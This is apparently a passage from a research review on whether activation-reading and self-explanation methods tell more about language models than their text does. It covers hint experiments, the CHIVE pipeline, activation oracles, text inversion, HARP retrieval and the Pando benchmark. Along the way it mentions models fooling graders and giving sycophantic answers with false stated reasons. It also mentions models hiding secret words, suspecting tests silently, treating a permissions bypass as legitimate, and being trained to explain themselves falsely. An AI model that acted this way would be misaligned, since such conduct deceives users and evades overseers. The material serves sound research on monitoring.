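On exact match, the target's own explainer leads the outside model by 25 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. Much of this lead comes from content match. In this task, the content is always the target's answer to the question without the hint. A near-copy of the target can find that answer by ignoring the hint and answering the question, which is roughly the experiment whose result it has to predict. An outside model has to learn which questions the target gets wrong and what wrong answers it gives.

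The last column gives the proportion of verdicts (changed or unchanged) that were correct when the explainer named the right answer. For Qwen, the explainer may get most of these verdicts right simply by assuming that Qwen always follows the hint. The hint names a random letter, so it should match Qwen's own answer about a quarter of the time. Qwen's answer changed on 929 of 1,395 test questions. If every change was towards the hint, Qwen followed the hint in about 89% of the cases where it would otherwise have answered differently. A predictor that named Qwen's own answer correctly 90.6% of the time and always assumed that Qwen follows the hint would have an exact match of about 83%, almost the same as the trained explainer's.

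Llama followed its less direct hint only about half the time, so assuming that it always or never does works less well. Both explainers learned something about when Llama follows the hint, since their verdicts were right in 84–85% of the cases where they predicted its answer correctly. The outside model was nearly as good at this as Llama itself. Its exact match is lower almost entirely because it predicted fewer of Llama's answers correctly.

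The explainer's prompt leaves out the answer the target gives when it sees the hint, which anyone using the model would see. Leaving it out handicaps an outside predictor more than a near-copy of the target, which can work out the answer itself. By the same reasoning as above, the answer differs from the hint in about 38% of Llama's test cases, and in those cases seeing it would reveal that the target had ignored the hint.

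If Qwen were given Llama's answers, it could get all of those cases right. If it still named Llama's answer in 67.8% of the rest, its exact match would rise from 56.7 to about 80. Llama's own score would rise to about 85, so its lead would shrink from 7 points to 5. With Qwen as the target, the lead would shrink from 25 points to about 17. These estimates are rough, because the remaining questions are probably harder than average. Even so, part of the apparent privileged access seems to be knowledge of an answer that an outside observer can normally see.

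A trivial rule that always predicts "unchanged" and repeats the visible answer would also nearly match Llama's trained explainer on exact match. Llama's answer stayed the same on 877 of its 1,395 test questions, so the rule would score 62.9%, compared with 63.8% for the explainer. But the rule would score only about 39 on has-changed F1, and its exact match for Qwen would be 33%.

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, had very different results. Llama scored 18.2 on exact match when explaining itself, below the untrained model's 21.0, and Qwen explained Llama better than Llama did, scoring 33.1. When the target was Qwen, Qwen scored 62.7 and Llama scored 14.6.

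Li and colleagues argued for privileged access even then, because each model explained itself better than it explained the other. But that comparison changes the target, and one target may be easier to predict. In the February version, the target's own explainer also does better than the other model's when the target is held fixed. The model that predicts Llama better differs between the two versions, so Llama's 7-point lead is less secure than the standard errors of about 1.3 points suggest.

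### Planted cues and ordinary edits

A planted hint is an unusually easy cause to identify because the researchers put it in the prompt and ask only about it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tested both planted hints and more varied edits. They trained a model to write reasoning that helps a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to a changed prompt. The reasoning is the explanation, and the baseline is an "outcome-only" simulator that sees the original prompt and answer but not the reasoning. As in the 2020 work of Hase and colleagues, they measured the benefit of the reasoning as the simulator's accuracy with it minus its accuracy without it.

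When prompts contained planted cues, such as a professor's opinion, the training improved the simulator's predictions by about 35 points. The outcome-only simulator's predictions stayed about as good as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. Before training, the simulator detected 12% of the answers that depended on the cue in a set of entailment problems. After training, it detected 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%.

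For the more varied edits, a language model rewrote the questions, for example by asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". The gain on these edits was only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, the outcome-only simulator also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict but its reasoning had not become more informative. Without the baseline, readers would have attributed this gain to the reasoning too.

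Hase and Potts kept only the rewritten questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed just by answering the question itself. This makes the test a better measure of the reasoning's value, but it also weakens the baseline, so the results don't show how well text alone would do on an ordinary sample of edits.

Training on one kind of edit did not help with the other. It also helped little with cues that argue against an answer. On a 100-point measure that combines detection and false alarms, the score rose from 53 to 57 for those cues and from 34 to 72 for cues that argue for an answer.

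### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

In *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, Adam Karvonen and three colleagues planted no cues at all. They built a pipeline called CHIVE, which finds odd behaviour in a model's ordinary answers and tests what causes it:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
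2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
3. An agent, also based on Opus 4.6, edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments.
4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10 go into the evaluation.

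In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min

Gemma answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the highest value is 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers (87%). When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the rate fell to 1 of 30 (3%). With the names "upper" and "lower", it was 57%. Adding a code comment that explained what the parameters do reduced the rate only to 73%. Gemma was apparently relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.

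The agent's written explanation may be wrong or incomplete, so Karvonen's team uses only the measured outcomes as labels. Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The team labels a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, labels it false if the change was at most 15, and discards it otherwise. With 30 answers per prompt, chance alone can easily move the measured difference by 10 points, so the gap between the thresholds prevents many wrong labels.

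The design also removes some of the cues that make feature-description tests easy to game. The false claims come from edits that seemed promising enough for the agent to try, and the model that describes each edit isn't shown its result, so the wording can't reveal it. Filters also remove vague mechanisms, results that don't reproduce, and edits that change several things at once. After filtering, 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B remain.

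### Adding tools that read activations

Claude Opus 4.8 then had to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In the transcript-only baseline, it saw the conversation, including the target's answer, and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle answers a question about the activations from a chosen part of the conversation.
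- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activations at up to 32 tokens per call.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at up to 32 tokens per call, with their labels.

The predictor could not edit the prompt or patch activations, because that would mean running the experiment or something close to it. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for Gemma with three predictors.

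| Predictor has access to | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar. Varying the number of calls from two to ten, or the tokens read per call from 16 to 64, made no significant difference. Karvonen's team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't improve the results either.

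The tools changed between 8% and 16% of the predictor's yes-or-no answers, mostly towards "the edit has no effect". Without tools, Opus was right on 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. With the natural-language autoencoder, it was right on 63% of the true claims and 81% of the false ones. The autoencoder mainly made Opus less likely to predict a change, which lowered its overall accuracy by about 2 points.

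The team looked for an explanation in the autoencoder's descriptions. These usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading every token in the conversation, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

Weaker hints were common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Alone, they predicted the labels with an area under the curve of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the area under the curve by only 0.001, so the predictor could apparently get nearly all of this information from the text. An activation oracle may be able to recover the wording of a conversation from its activations, but this doesn't help a predictor that already has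 the conversation.

In earlier runs, a tool helped the predictor in one case and misled it in another. In the case where it helped, Gemma had explained the expression "\*&a5", in code produced by a decompiler, as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned optimisation but never decompilers. From this, the predictor correctly inferred that Gemma would give the same explanation without the surrounding code, and raised its probability from 0.25 to 0.72.

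In the other case, the user hadn't named a Twitch channel, and Gemma chose "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and since xqc is one, the predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would change Gemma's choice, from 0.56 to 0.32. The correct answer was that it would.

The task itself may be part of the difficulty. The activations come from the original prompt, while the label depends on what the target does with a different one. An activation can show that Gemma represents the idea of a range, but not necessarily what Gemma would do without that idea. Karvonen's team thinks causal questions may require access to the weights or circuits, or the activations may contain the answer but current tools fail to extract it.

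### How far the result extends

Most of the behaviours that CHIVE found are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. In their August 2026 summary, Karvonen and colleagues contrast them with the behaviours that Anthropic investigates before releasing a model, such as writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent behaviours of this second kind more distinctly, which would give the tools more to detect. The same kinds of tools helped in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to hide something that did not appear in the text.

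CHIVE also stands in for cases that nobody can check. Anyone who can run the target can make the edit and observe the result, so predicting it has no practical use in itself. Investigators rely on the tools when they can't run a clean experiment, for instance to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. The team doesn't think the results rule out such uses. But a statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have held back, and that is a causal claim of the kind the tools failed to support. The team recommends treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

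Karvonen's team used another text-only baseline to test a possible defence of the tools, that they are better at suggesting hypotheses than at choosing between them. They took four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped to explain a model's behaviour, and described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the cause. In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The hardest case for a first guess was about planning ahead in a poem. Opus 4.1 named the cause first in only two attempts there, but had it in the top three in eight.

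The team wrote those descriptions after learning the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Producing a plausible hypothesis also doesn't establish that it is true. Still, the result suggests that someone who had only seen the behaviour could have come up with these explanations.

Letting Qwen3-8B reason visibly before answering raised the transcript-only baseline's score to 0.87. The tools still added nothing, even on the 933 claims where the baseline had been unsure.

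### Training models to predict their own reactions

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen's team trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about itself and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each example takes a conversation in which the model has already answered and adds a question about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The predictor therefore sees the target's answer, unlike the explainers in the hint task of Li and colleagues.

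The team then tested the models on hints, which this training had not included. In one test, users gave their opinion of who was at fault in a personal conflict. In the other, exam questions came with hints such as a professor's opinion. In each test, the hint had changed the answer in half of the 300 cases. The accuracies below are calculated from the published rates of true and false positives.

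| Target | Predictor | User's opinion | Exam cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 50% | 50% |
| | Qwen3-8B, trained | 87% | 65% |
| | Opus 4.8, transcript only | 78% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 50% | 59% |
| | Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 56% | 72% |
| | Opus 4.8, transcript only | 65% | 80% |

Training helped in every case, but Opus, without training on the labels, did better in three of the four comparisons. The exam test contains a shortcut that favours a capable reader. The cues point to random options, and in every item the target's answer agrees with the cue. If that answer is correct, the target would probably have chosen it without the cue. Opus can often tell whether an exam answer is correct, and the team thinks this probably contributed to its score.

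On new claims from the pipeline, both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus in area under the curve. When the team restored the claims it had filtered out, the trained models scored slightly higher than Opus, by 0.015 for Qwen3-8B and 0.033 for the larger model. The advantage came mainly from behaviours with vague causes, where experience with the target's tendencies may help more than careful reading.

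Opus had no such experience, so these comparisons don't establish whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself. Answering that requires the cross-model test already described. In that test, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from the same 23,944 claims about each target, and the outside model did as well as the target itself, so the labels and the visible text were enough to reach that accuracy.

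This conflicts with the hint results of Li and colleagues, who used the same pair of models. Karvonen's team suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that models first have to learn a target's general habits, which takes more data when the behaviours are diverse. Two differences between the tasks may also matter. The outside model in CHIVE can see the target's answer, so it doesn't have the handicap described above. In the hint task, a near-copy of the target can get most of the result by answering one multiple-choice question, while CHIVE requires predicting how often a behaviour would appear in many long answers to an edited prompt.

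The team had less success training models to write full explanations of their behaviour. The explanations helped weak simulators predict the effects of edits, but strong simulators did better with the transcript alone, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

### When a model's behaviour departs from its labels

Outside models have the same labels to learn from, so matching the target's accuracy is possible whenever the labels reveal enough about its behaviour. The models that Guo and colleagues trained are a harder case, because they came to describe their own current behaviour even where the labels were wrong about it. For Qwen3-8B, the labels recorded how the original model reacted to the removal of a cue, and training minimised

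L = L_explanation + λ · KL(original ‖ current)

The second term penalises changes in the model's ordinary answers, but they still drifted somewhat. A predictor that had only learned the patterns in the labels should keep describing the original model. But when the old labels and the current behaviour differed, Qwen's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for the stories of personal conflict and 63% for refusals.

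The effect persisted even when all the labels came from Llama, which reacted the same way as Qwen on only 53% of the examples. However, the accuracy of Qwen's explanations about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

Explanations could also agree with behaviour because learning them changed the model's answers. A further experiment by Guo and colleagues makes this less likely to account for all of the agreement. They trained a model on explanations for ordinary exam questions and, at the same time, on answers to nonsense questions in the same format. It received no explanations for the nonsense questions, yet it predicted the effect of removing their hints with 90.5% accuracy. A model that had not learned the nonsense answers predicted its reactions only at chance.

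An outside model that had learned the same answers might have done as well on those questions. Its task would be harder on new nonsense questions, where the target had received neither answers nor explanations and was still right 79.8% of the time. These questions have no correct answer, and the target's responses without the hint were close to random, so general knowledge would help little in predicting them. The target was given the whole question, so it could work out its response from its own weights.

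## Explainers that recover the input text from activations

An explainer that receives only activations can still use the shortcuts described so far, even though it never sees the text. The target model computed those activations from a text, and they usually preserve much of it. The explainer can recover the text, which researchers call text inversion, and answer from that, much as an input-only baseline would.

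Suppose the target reads a fragment that includes "The iPhone 4s can also run iOS", and the explainer has to name the company that developed the product. Text inversion then takes four steps:

1. The target processes the fragment, and its state at each token picks up information about that token and earlier ones.
2. Researchers save the states at one layer and insert them into the explainer's prompt.
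3. The explainer recovers some of the wording, perhaps only that the text mentions an iPhone.
4. The explainer has learned in its own training that Apple makes the iPhone, so it answers "Apple".

The target probably stores the same fact, but the explainer's answer doesn't depend on it. If h is the activation, q the question and x̂ a possible reconstruction of the text, the probability of an answer a is

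p(a | h, q) = Σ p(x̂ | h) · p(a | x̂, q)

where the sum runs over all possible reconstructions. The second factor doesn't contain h, so anything else in the activation has no effect on the answer. The explainer needn't write the reconstruction down, because steps 3 and 4 can both happen inside its layers. A correct answer therefore looks the same whether or not it came from text inversion.

### Answering from the text alone

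Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, whose text-only baseline came up earlier, tested two activation-reading methods on fragments like this one. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) takes the activations of every token at one layer and inserts them into a copy of the target model that has been trained to answer questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts only the last token's activation, into a copy without this training. It tries each layer of that copy and gets credit if any answer is right, so with Llama it has 32 attempts at each question. The baseline is another copy without this training, which reads the fragment and the question. For all three, the correct answer has to appear within the first 20 tokens of the output.

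| Fact to retrieve | Questions | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Country a dish comes from | 36 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
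| Average, Llama | | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Average, Ministral | | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The first six rows are for Llama. Neither method has a higher average than the text-only baseline on either model. However, the averages give the 36 questions about dishes as much weight as the 1,344 about athletes' positions, and LIT did significantly better than the baseline on both sets about athletes. If every question counted equally, LIT would lead by 0.71 to 0.66 on Llama, while the baseline would still lead by 0.69 to 0.66 on Ministral. The activations may have helped a little on Llama, but the 20-token limit could also explain some of LIT's lead, because LIT had learned in training to answer briefly and the baseline was often wordy.

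The Patchscopes scores are less reliable. The average for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same experiment one input at a time instead of across several processors, though it stayed well below the baseline.

Tests like these can show that the target's processing has preserved the relevant part of the input. They can't show what the target has added from its own knowledge, because the explainer has the same knowledge and could have added it itself.

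### Reconstructing the text first

Equal scores don't establish that LIT uses text inversion. To test whether it could, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues separated reconstructing the text from answering the questions. They trained models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its layer 15 activations. They then had an ordinary copy of the target model answer the questions from each reconstruction, without any activations.

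Reconstructions from the activations of every token were almost perfect, scoring 95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which 100 means an exact match. With only the last token's activation from Llama, reconstructions scored 13 when a small model called T5-Base produced them and 6 when Llama did. For example, the fragment "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was recovered exactly from all its activations. From one activation, T5-Base produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which has the right structure but the wrong stadium.

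With reconstructions from all the activations, average accuracy on Llama was 0.64, the same as LIT's. On Ministral it was 0.68, compared with LIT's 0.61. Text inversion is therefore enough to explain LIT's average scores on these tasks.

The results for single activations are mixed. T5-Base's reconstructions averaged 0.31 on Llama, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. They led to more correct answers than Patchscopes on currencies, dishes and products, but far fewer on athletes and stars (0.05 against 0.28 on stars).

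Much of the Patchscopes score comes from its many attempts, though. With one attempt at layer 15, its average fell to about 0.10, and the reconstructions did better on five of the six sets. Text reconstructed from a single activation can therefore be enough to answer some questions, but these reconstructions don't account for everything Patchscopes gets right.

### When the explainer and the target know different things

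The clearest way to tell whose knowledge an answer reflects is to give the target facts that the explainer lacks. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues did this by inventing 72 people, each with a country, a sport, a board game, and a favourite food, drink and kind of music. For each person, language models wrote 250 short biographies and 250 interviews, and the researchers fine-tuned the target on them. The explainer never saw these texts. There were three versions of the data:

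- In the typical version, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the facts at random, so Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the names and the facts are made up. Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The target's input was then only "My name is" followed by a name, and the explainer had to complete statements about that person, such as "The country of origin for...". The table gives the average accuracy over the six facts for Llama.

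| Version | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 15% | 33% | 23% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An explainer can beat a badly configured text baseline by a huge margin and still be guessing from the text. In the first row, LIT scored twice as high as the baseline, and on Ministral it named the right country for 100% of people, compared with 3% for the text-only baseline. But on the shuffled version, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 1%, so the first row alone isn't enough to conclude that LIT was reading the target's knowledge. The baseline scored low on the typical version mostly because it refused or gave long-winded answers that ran past the 20-token limit.

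On the shuffled version, LIT's accuracy on countries was 94% when the researchers scored it against the original, stereotypical facts instead of the ones Llama had learned. Llama had learned, for example, that Mohammad Aziz was French, but LIT was evidently getting the name from the activations and inferring a country from it.

Patchscopes did somewhat better on the shuffled version, with 24% on sports and 27% on board games. Both categories have few common answers, and Patchscopes had 32 guesses. An ordinary Llama that made 32 guesses from the text alone scored 19% on both.

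The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret, because the activations may not have contained the facts the explainer was asked for. The fine-tuned target could complete statements about the fantasy people with an accuracy between 50% and 92%, depending on the fact, but it may not retrieve someone's favourite sport just from reading their name.

A second experiment gives some support to this possibility. The researchers used 200 fantasy people, with at most ten options for each fact, and trained a simple classifier to read the facts from the target's activations. On 40 people it had not been trained on, the classifier was right about 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing evenly among ten options, so the activations may have held little usable information about these facts. LIT scored 24% once its explainer had also learned about the fantasy world, including the possible answers.

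In the reverse experiment, the explainer had learned the fantasy facts but the target had not. LIT scored 27% and Patchscopes 37%. These correct answers can't have come from the target, because it hadn't learned the facts. This result shows that the methods can present the explainer's knowledge as the target's, even if the earlier scores of zero don't prove that they fail to read what is there.

### Activation oracles with and without activations

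Activation oracles are particularly well equipped to use text inversion because about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples require them to predict words just before or after the activations they receive. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on tasks chosen so that recovering nearby words wouldn't help.

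In one task, Qwen was solving a puzzle that sometimes lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers found 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in the solution to either version. For each phrase, they gave the oracle the activations from both versions and asked whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

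The other two results were similar. When Qwen was about to answer an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept predicting "10" and "12", even for a problem whose answer was −8369. The oracle was also poor at detecting when Qwen had changed its answer to please the user but given other reasons, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.60 on 20 samples, half of them controls.

Bauer and colleagues attribute the poor result on sycophancy largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "no", which they also saw in their own test. But this tendency shouldn't lower the area under the curve, so it can't explain why they measured a much higher one. The small sample and the different test conditions are more likely reasons.

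The oracle did better at explaining why Qwen was about to revise its reasoning, given the activations on only a few tokens, such as "Wait". About 10% of its 2,300 answers were both correct and specific. A language model that read the preceding text could match about half of these, leaving roughly 100 that it couldn't. On a set of 181 questions, a model that read only the same few tokens got none right, while one that also read the user's prompt got 51 right.

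To see what the remaining successes depended on, Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning to give Qwen a different reason to hesitate, but kept the probed tokens the same. In one case, Qwen had checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and they changed this to a check of the last digit. The oracle's explanation changed to match, but "units digit" appeared in the text just before the probed tokens. In the 15 edited cases, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before the probed tokens. Since the probed tokens hadn't changed, the oracle was getting information from the activations, but apparently only about the words that came before those tokens.

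The oracle was also tested without activations, on questions about topics that Qwen censors, including the Tiananmen Square massacre and the detention camps in Xinjiang. It often revealed what Qwen was withholding when it had activations, but sometimes revealed more without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well as the oracle on most prompts. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen, so it already has the censored information, and its training seems to have weakened the tendency to withhold it.

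Accuracy didn't fall, so the correct answers in this case are no evidence that the oracle was reading Qwen's activations. If accuracy had fallen, the unfamiliar input could have been the cause, because the oracle was trained with activations.

Some results were positive. Jakkli and colleagues added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to Qwen's activations, and the oracle detected it while the generated text still looked normal to another language model. The oracle also chose the right reason for a revision in 10 of 15 multiple-choice questions, compared with 7 for a model that read the same tokens. Jakkli and colleagues think the limitations can be fixed. They recommend that future evaluations include a run without activations and tasks that control for text inversion.

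### Training questions that the text doesn't answer

Bauer and colleagues tried to remove the incentive for text inversion from the training data. In LatentQA, the conversational part of that data, the target received a long prompt and the oracle answered questions about details in it. An oracle can learn to do this by recovering the prompt. If the activations don't contain the detail, training rewards a plausible guess, which may be one reason oracles make things up.

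In their replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits one of the target's chains of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question has to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, the activations may indicate which method the target is likely to use before the text mentions it. The oracle receives activations from the first part only.

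They measured the effect with AObench, a set of eleven tests on which a score of 0 represents chance. Replacing LatentQA raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. Three further changes raised it to 0.435: the oracle received activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, its word-prediction training used text the target had written itself, and the researchers inserted the activations at double the strength.

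It is unclear how much of this gain comes from less text inversion. In one test, the oracle must identify the subject of the text, which it can do by recovering a few words. Another test, similar in idea to the missing-information task, gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. Bauer and colleagues consider this test especially promising, and the new oracle did much better on it.

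Even this test only shows that the oracle uses the activations. An activation on "Wait" can contain earlier words as well as anything the target has inferred from them, and the oracle could pass by recovering the words. The "units digit" example would count as a success. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the oracle with a model that reads all the earlier text. Bauer and colleagues describe an early attempt at this, which was inconclusive.

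They also trained oracles on narrow tasks, such as predicting specific properties of a chain of thought. These oracles consistently matched simple linear classifiers trained on the same activations but never clearly beat them.

### Looking up similar activations

Alternatively, trained explainers may mostly recall training texts whose activations resemble the new activation. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, compare trained explainers to a "lossy database" of activations and texts. To test this, they built a lossless database of 26 million activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B from about 3,900 documents and stored each activation with the text around its token.

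Their system, HARP, gives a language model access to this store. It receives an unknown activation, looks up the most similar ones and reads their texts. If these have a theme in common, such as music, it averages their activations to get a direction u of length 1. It then removes that direction from the original activation a:

a′ = a − (u · a) u

Searching again with a′ can reveal a second theme that the first had hidden. Nobody has to train an explainer, and covering a new subject only requires adding documents. For example, the researchers added legal text when the store had too little for a test on bills from the US Congress.

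| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (area under the curve) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related texts | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Naming a secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Identifying the user's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP also named more of the main subjects of a passage than either trained method. But the table is weaker evidence for retrieval than it looks, because only the secret-word test relies on a lookup. For the other rows, HARP wrote its own pairs of contrasting sentences, ran them through the target model and used the difference between their activations as a classifier. The comparison in the detection tests was also unequal, because HARP could pick out the token where the concept was strongest, while the oracle received a single activation averaged over the whole text.

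In the secret-word test, which used a Gemma model fine-tuned to give hints about a word without saying it, HARP came within 7 percentage points of the oracle with a single search. Much of what the oracle does on this test may therefore be finding similar activations.

HARP searches the store with the activation itself and has no access to the text that produced it, so this lookup is not an input-only baseline. It is a more capable version of the nearest-neighbour baseline for feature descriptions, and it measures how much a method can get from an activation without training.

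In the secret-word test, the prompts were generic requests for a hint, and neither method saw the target's reply. A predictor with only the prompt could only guess the word, while the lookup found the right word or a closely related one 73% of the time. A tie between HARP and an oracle would suggest that the oracle's training had added little, but it wouldn't mean that the activation was unnecessary.

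### When recovered text is worth having

Defenders of activation-reading methods can reply that recovering text from a vector is a real reading of the activation, because the explainer decodes thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret by eye, and what it recovers was in them. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses text inversion as its method. One model reconstructs the text from the last token's activation, and a second model answers questions using only the reconstruction.

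They first trained the reconstructing model to reproduce the original text word for word. They then had it write eight reconstructions of each text and trained it to prefer the better ones. A reconstruction counted as better if another model could use it to answer more questions about the text's gist and details, and if it had the right names and numbers.

On texts of up to 64 tokens, the best version for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.63 on questions about the gist and 0.62 on questions about details. The strongest earlier method scored 0.45 and 0.53, and an activation oracle scored 0.38 and 0.47. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the same language model provided the training rewards and the final scores. After preference training, the reconstructions were also more repetitive. In 37% of them, at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 1.5% before.

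This approach lets people read the intermediate text, so if the final answer is wrong, they can check whether the reconstruction was wrong or the second model misread it. An ordinary explainer does both steps at once, so people can't check them separately. It is also clear that the method describes only the input. All the questions were about the original text, so a model that could read it would answer nearly all of them.

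Recovered text can be useful when the question is what one activation contains. The full prompt can't answer that, because it is the same for every token and layer. In the experiments of Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, reconstructions from a single activation gave an average accuracy of about 0.21 at layer 7 and between 0.26 and 0.31 at layer 15, depending on the reconstructing model. This suggests that more of the text is recoverable from the last token's state in the middle of Llama than at earlier layers. Such comparisons need care, because an explainer can fail to report what an activation contains. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found oracles that failed to name a concept even though a simple classifier could detect it inside them.

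Recovered text is usually redundant for monitoring because the transcript is already available, as it was to the predictors in the CHIVE experiments. Bauer and colleagues write that if a model without activations matched their oracles on every task, the oracles would still be useful for studying what a particular activation contains and for auditing different models, but would be no better than the text for monitoring.

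Recovered text can also mislead when an explainer adds its own knowledge to it. In the shuffled test, LIT correctly recovered the name Mohammad Aziz but added "Pakistan", which did not reflect what the target had learned.

However, text inversion doesn't explain every success. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave identical prompts to models fine-tuned to conceal different words. The explanations of a model's activations named that model's secret word at 12–25% of tokens and another model's word at no more than 2.8%.

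## Tests that the input text cannot answer

In their secret-word experiment, Torrielli and colleagues held the text fixed and varied the model, which limits how well any text-only predictor can do. Suppose k fine-tuned copies of a model read the same text, and the correct answer differs between copies. A predictor that sees only the text has to treat every copy alike, so its average accuracy can't exceed

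max_a (number of copies with answer a) / k

With three copies and three different words, the limit is one third, even for a predictor that is given all three words. A larger text model or more training can't raise that limit.

The limit holds only if nothing else reveals which copy is being explained. If the copies write different replies, a predictor that reads them may be able to guess the word. An explainer that starts from a fine-tuned copy's weights may be able to produce the word without receiving any activation, so it should start from the original model. Researchers should also test it on copies that it did not see in training, because it could otherwise learn to recognise each copy from its activations and recall the answer. The test with invented people described earlier uses the same idea, since the target had learned facts that its prompt didn't mention.

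### Planted decision rules

Pando, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, applies this design to yes-or-no decisions. In one scenario, the model reads ten fields describing a car, such as brand, year, condition and price, and recommends whether to buy it. The other two scenarios involve choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy.

Each model follows its own randomly drawn decision tree. The simplest trees use one field, for example "yes if the car is used", and the deepest use four. The same car can therefore get a yes from one model and a no from another. The researchers keep the two answers roughly balanced, so the description alone does little to predict a model's decision.

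The 720 models include 20 for each combination of four tree depths, three scenarios and three kinds of explanation. Each is a copy of Google's Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on 100,000 examples and kept only if it answered more than 95% of new examples correctly. A third learned to give the true reason after each answer, and another third a false reason taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. The rest learned only to answer. To get an explanation, the researchers start the model's reply with its own answer and "because", then let the model continue.

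Every method receives ten examples, so even a text-based method has some information about the rule. GPT-5.1 infers the rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 other inputs. The last two rows of the table use no language model. All figures are percentages of correct predictions.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
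| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
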